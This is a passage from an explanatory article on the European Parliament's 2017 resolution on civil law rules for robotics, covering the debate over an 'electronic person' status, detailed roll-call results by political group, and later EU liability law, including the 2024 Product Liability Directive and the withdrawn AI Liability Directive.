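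Manufacturers might also use an electronic person to avoid paying. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who signed the letter, told Delcker that the idea was a "slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert who had no part in the letter, told Gizmodo that it "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". Neither had evidence that manufacturers were behind the proposal, but the risk is real. A firm could give dangerous work to a robot with a small fund and leave victims with whatever the fund held.

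Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to support the price of tin. The council was a legal person separate from its members. It ran up large debts and could not pay them when the price collapsed in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, but Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the states did not owe the money. Courts rarely hold the people who control a company liable for its debts. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring every electronic person to carry enough insurance, but the insurance would then compensate victims and legal personality would add little.

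There was also doubt about whether the EU could create such a status. At a Utrecht University seminar described on RENFORCE Blog, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries said that Article 114, the legal basis MEPs had named, might be available, but that an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve.

### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April 2018. According to Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said the critics had read only part of the report, which had called for a study of what a legal status would imply, not for the status itself. She herself preferred the risk management approach.

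Delvaux described the request correctly, since even her draft listed the electronic person as one of several solutions for the Commission to explore. But she had earlier been more favourable to the idea. In July 2016 she told Weng that "e-personality" could be "a possible way forward" for robots with more advanced AI and the ability to learn, though only as a second step, after more urgent problems such as self-driving cars and drones. Her draft recitals also called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. The draft did not mention risk management.

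Delvaux told Delcker that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate and that Parliament might conclude that electronic personality "is not a good idea". This explanation fits the record better than the suggestion that her critics had misread her.

### What EU lawmakers did instead

In November 2019, the Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies advised against electronic personality. It concluded that the law could attribute the harm to existing people and organisations. An electronic person would need its own assets, which in practice would cap liability. The group was more favourable to the other ideas, recommending strict liability for operators of some risky technologies in public places and seeing a role for compulsory insurance where harm could be frequent or severe. Compensation funds could help victims with valid claims that nobody could pay.

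Parliament took a similar position in October 2020, in a new request to the Commission. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", since harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. MEPs passed the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

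MEPs now wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, which an annex would list. The law would presume that operators of other systems were at fault unless they proved otherwise. MEPs rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. They also proposed capping strict liability for death or injury at €2 million, which is hard to reconcile with their 2017 opposition to special limits on compensation for injury.

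Instead of that law, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which kept to fault-based claims but would have made them easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The directive would not have made insurance compulsory. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Some MEPs and member states resisted, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission left open whether it would try again, as Bird & Bird notes in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

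The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, did become law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive deals with much of the problem MEPs described in 2017:

- Software counts as a product, apart from free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.
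- In judging whether a product is defective, courts have to consider the effect of its ability to go on learning after it is sold. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.
- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they must presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

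In the invented crash, the cyclist and the owners of the car and house could claim from the manufacturer without having to reconstruct what the robot had learned. A cap like the one in Delvaux's draft could not reduce their claims, because national law is not allowed to limit the manufacturer's liability to them. A defect would still have to be proved or presumed. Without a defect, they would depend on national law.

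The directive does not require manufacturers to insure robots. EU law on compulsory motor insurance covers self-driving cars but not a delivery robot that moves at walking pace, because it applies only to vehicles designed to go faster than 25 km/h, or faster than 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg. The directive also does not create a European compensation fund. It allows member states to set up their own schemes, preferably without public money, for victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

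## How MEPs voted and how the Commission replied

JURI approved the committee report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Other committees had approved their opinions, which the European Parliament published with the report, by similarly large majorities the previous October: environment and public health by 61 votes to none, industry by 54 to 1 with 3 abstentions, and internal market by 35 to 1 with 1 abstention. Each committee was voting on its own suggestions, so these results do not measure support for the register or the electronic person. Both ideas met much more resistance in the full Parliament.

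### Two totals for one resolution

Parliament has published two results for the vote of 16 February. Its press release gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. Parliament's procedure file, the web page that tracks the report's progress, gives 451, 138 and 20, and Parltrack repeats those figures.

The press release is right. The official minutes, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), give 396, 123 and 85 for the resolution as a whole, and the names listed under each choice add up to the same totals. The procedure file's figures appear a few lines higher in the results table, beside the second part of recital AD. That vote was on the single word "strictly", in a passage saying that manufacturers, operators, owners or users "could be held strictly liable" for what a robot does. Whoever filled in the file probably copied the wrong line.

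The mistaken figure of 451 votes in favour makes the result look less close than it was. An Article 225 request needs a majority of all MEPs, which meant 376 of the 751 seats. The resolution received 396 votes, 20 more than it needed, whereas 451 would have been 75 more. If 21 supporters had abstained or been absent, it would have failed despite having three times as many votes for it as against.

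### What the separate votes were about

Before the final vote, MEPs voted on individual passages, using the paragraph numbers of the committee report. Some of these were roll-call votes, in which Parliament records each MEP's choice by name. Others were split votes on parts of a paragraph. The most relevant were these:

| Passage | Words at issue | For–against–abstained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
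| § 2, first part | A register where "relevant and necessary" | No count recorded | Kept |
| § 2, second part | Whether an EU agency should manage the register | 412–202–14 | Kept |
| Recital AC, second part | Whether the law needs a new category for robots | 433–170–7 | Kept |
| § 59(f) | Amendments to delete the electronic person | 285–313–20 | Kept |
| § 59(g) | Collective claims by consumers | No count recorded | Removed |
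| Recital K | Examining a tax on robots' work | 288–302–22 | Removed |
| Recital L | Wealth and influence in the hands of a minority | 309–301–9 | Kept |
| § 44, second part | A debate that would include a general basic income | 286–328–8 | Removed |

The 412 votes on paragraph 2 supported asking the Commission to investigate whether an agency should manage the register, not the register itself. MEPs approved the register without a roll call, so nobody can say how many wanted it or which groups they came from. In the annex, they voted separately on the register and on the agency's possible role, again without a roll call, and kept both.

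Parliament voted separately on point 59(f), which contained the electronic person proposal. More than 38 MEPs had tabled an amendment to delete it, and the Europe of Freedom and Direct Democracy group (EFDD), a Eurosceptic alliance, had tabled an identical one. Parliament rejected the amendments by 28 votes, so they would have passed if 15 MEPs had switched sides. Several MEPs later declared that they had meant to vote differently. Their corrections would have cut the margin to 25, but they do not alter the official result.

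Some of the 313 MEPs may have wanted only the study requested in point 59(f), not the legal status itself. MEPs were also much more willing to ask in a recital whether robots needed a new legal category than to keep the text's only example of one.

Paragraph 56 puts responsibility on a human and not a robot "at least at the present stage". The liberal group, the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe (ALDE), obtained a separate vote on those words, and MEPs kept them, again without a recorded count. Without them, Parliament would have ruled out a robot's responsibility altogether in the same resolution that asked the Commission to study it.

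### How the groups divided

The table shows the three most relevant roll-call votes as for–against–abstained. In the middle column, "for" means in favour of deleting the passage on electronic persons.

| Group | Agency and register (§ 2, second part) | Delete electronic person (§ 59(f)) | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP), centre-right | 171–10–1 | 65–103–13 | 165–4–11 |
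| Socialists and Democrats (S&D), centre-left | 171–1–0 | 24–140–0 | 158–1–0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA) | 45–0–0 | 43–2–0 | 35–6–4 |
| EFDD, Eurosceptic | 13–5–0 | 6–13–0 | 14–5–0 |
| ALDE, liberal | 4–58–0 | 51–10–2 | 10–43–6 |
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left (GUE/NGL) | 1–30–13 | 3–38–2 | 7–23–11 |
| Europe of Nations and Freedom (ENF), far right | 4–31–0 | 31–4–0 | 4–29–1 |
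| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 1–58–0 | 52–2–3 | 1–7–49 |
| No group | 2–9–0 | 10–1–0 | 2–5–3 |
| **Total** | **412–202–14** | **285–313–20** | **396–123–85** |

The two largest groups supplied 323 of the 396 votes for the resolution. The Greens and the EFDD brought the total to 372, four short of the 376 that Article 225 required. The resolution passed because 24 MEPs from outside those four groups also voted for it, including ten liberals who broke with the majority of their group. The ECR's 49 abstentions had the same effect in practice as votes against.

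The final vote is a poor guide to what MEPs thought of the proposed status of electronic person. Almost all the Greens wanted to delete it, but most of them supported the resolution that contained it. In the left-wing GUE/NGL group, a large majority voted to keep it, but only seven members supported the resolution.

The EPP was split. Its leader, Manfred Weber, voted to delete the clause on electronic persons, and so did Pavel Svoboda, who had told the chamber the day before that the report only raised questions for later legislation. Therese Comodini Cachia, the EPP's shadow rapporteur for the report, voted to keep it. Of the 24 S&D members who voted for deletion, 17 were Italian. Most EFDD members voted against the amendment their own group had tabled. Delvaux voted to keep the clause, which is consistent with her later explanation that she wanted the idea studied.

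### Reasons for and against

The supporters gave fairly general reasons. The EPP Group's *AI* (2017), a statement from the day of the vote, argued that civil law had to adapt to encourage innovation, deal with liability for damage and set ethical standards. It also welcomed the resolution as the start of a timely debate. Greens/EFA's *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017) stressed open standards and legal access to the source code of AI programs, and mentioned the proposed agency. Both groups presented the resolution as good for innovation, though some critics attacked it as harmful to innovation.

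ALDE showed its objections by asking for separate votes on passages including those on the agency, the electronic person, collective claims and the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem. The agency was clearly contentious, since Kaja Kallas had already tried to delete it from the text in committee and 58 liberals voted against giving it a possible role in running the register.

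ALDE also disliked language that treated automation as a threat. In paragraph 3, MEPs wanted robots to complement human capabilities and not replace them. ALDE members cast 59 of the 78 votes against the part about replacement. Only eight of them voted for the warning in paragraph 32 that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. Parliament kept both passages. ALDE got its way on the robot tax and basic income, but the proposals for an agency and an electronic person remained, which probably explains why most of the group still voted no. Its shadow rapporteur, Jean-Marie Cavada, also voted no.

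The ECR had similar objections. Angel Dzhambazki, its shadow rapporteur, had warned in committee against regulating too early, and nearly all the group's members opposed both the agency clause and electronic personhood. Most of them, including Dzhambazki, then abstained on the report itself. Arne Gericke, who had compared the report to a pulp novel, was one of seven in the group who voted against it.

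GUE/NGL's vote is harder to explain. The group had voted 35 to 5 for the passage on basic income, so removing that passage may have lost the resolution some support on the left. But 30 of the group's members had also voted against the agency clause, and they could have had other objections to the text.

### What the full Parliament took out

In recital K of its report, JURI wrote that robots might take over much of the work people do without creating enough new jobs, which could weaken social security and increase inequality. It did not propose a robot tax, but thought that a tax on robots' work, or a fee for using and maintaining robots, should be "examined" as a way to support and retrain people who lost their jobs. The full Parliament deleted the whole recital, including the warning about jobs, by a margin of 14 votes.

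In paragraph 44, JURI had called for a debate on new employment models and on whether tax and social systems could last, "including the possible introduction of a general basic income". The request lost by 42 votes. S&D supported it by 165 to 3 and the Greens by 43 to 0. The EPP opposed it by 174 to 8, the ECR by 50 to 6 and ALDE by 48 to 12.

The EPP and ALDE both asked for separate votes on recital K, the basic income passage and point 59(g), a request that the Commission consider a way for consumers to claim compensation jointly from manufacturers. Parliament removed all three. Only point 59(g) was directly connected to liability. Its removal mattered most for small claims, such as those for floors scratched by a faulty cleaning robot, which are rarely worth pursuing alone.

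Parliament adopted Delvaux's report without most of what she wanted on jobs. In Parliament's press release, she said she was pleased that the report had been adopted but disappointed with the ALDE, EPP and ECR groups. She accused this "right-wing coalition" of refusing to take account of possible harm to the job market and of rejecting an open debate.

Her complaint about the debate is fair, since Parliament rejected even the passages that only called for one. She was also mostly right about who was responsible, since those three groups cast 272 of the 328 votes against the basic income passage, though all 35 ENF members who voted also opposed it. But in the final text, MEPs still asked the Commission to monitor which jobs robots create and destroy, and, by 582 votes to 34, to analyse what robotics and AI could do to national social security systems. They also kept, by eight votes, a recital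 on the risk that robotics could concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority.

The full Parliament made few additions. On a proposal from S&D, MEPs acknowledged a 2016 study of robots and other networked machines by Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit, which had helped to draw up the ethics charter in the annex. The study described possible risks for employment, privacy, safety and civil liability, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017). At ALDE's request, MEPs also softened a call to review the rules on cameras and sensors in robots, asking only for "clarification" of how the EU's new data protection regulation would apply.

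### The Commission's reply

The Commission hinted at its reply in the European Parliament debate of 15 February, before the vote. Its representative agreed that work on AI should follow ethical principles and called for more investment in understanding the technology and its effects on society. On the request for a liability law, he pointed out that EU legislation already applied to robots, citing the rules on machinery and general product safety, the planned rules on medical devices and the aviation rules then under revision. These laws did cover many robots, but they deal mainly with making products safe, and MEPs were asking who should pay after someone is hurt.

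The Commission's formal reply, SP(2017)310, is very probably the paper it published on 16 May 2017, three months after the vote. The National Law Review expected the initiatives in that paper to change EU law on product safety and liability, lead to ways of certifying and insuring self-driving cars, and bring substantial research funding.

The Commission accepted that the liability rules needed review, but it worked mainly through the existing product liability directive instead of drafting the new directive on robotics that MEPs had requested. It had already opened a public consultation on the 1985 directive in January 2017, a month before Parliament voted, so the resolution may have added pressure but did not start the review. In April 2018 the Commission promised a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules by mid-2019, but it did not publish the report until February 2020.

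Autonomous cars were the easiest case for insurance, because EU law already required motor insurance. Car insurance did not cover patients injured by care robots, and the Commission did not follow up with a general insurance requirement for robots or with the compensation fund Parliament had suggested.

The initiatives listed by the *National Law Review* included neither the register nor the agency, and the Commission did not propose either afterwards. Without criteria from the Commission for which robots to include, member states and manufacturers had nothing to prepare for.

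MEPs had asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for robots when it assessed the impact of its future robotics law. The Commission never proposed that law, so it never carried out the assessment. It left the question to an expert group, which advised against the new status in 2019.
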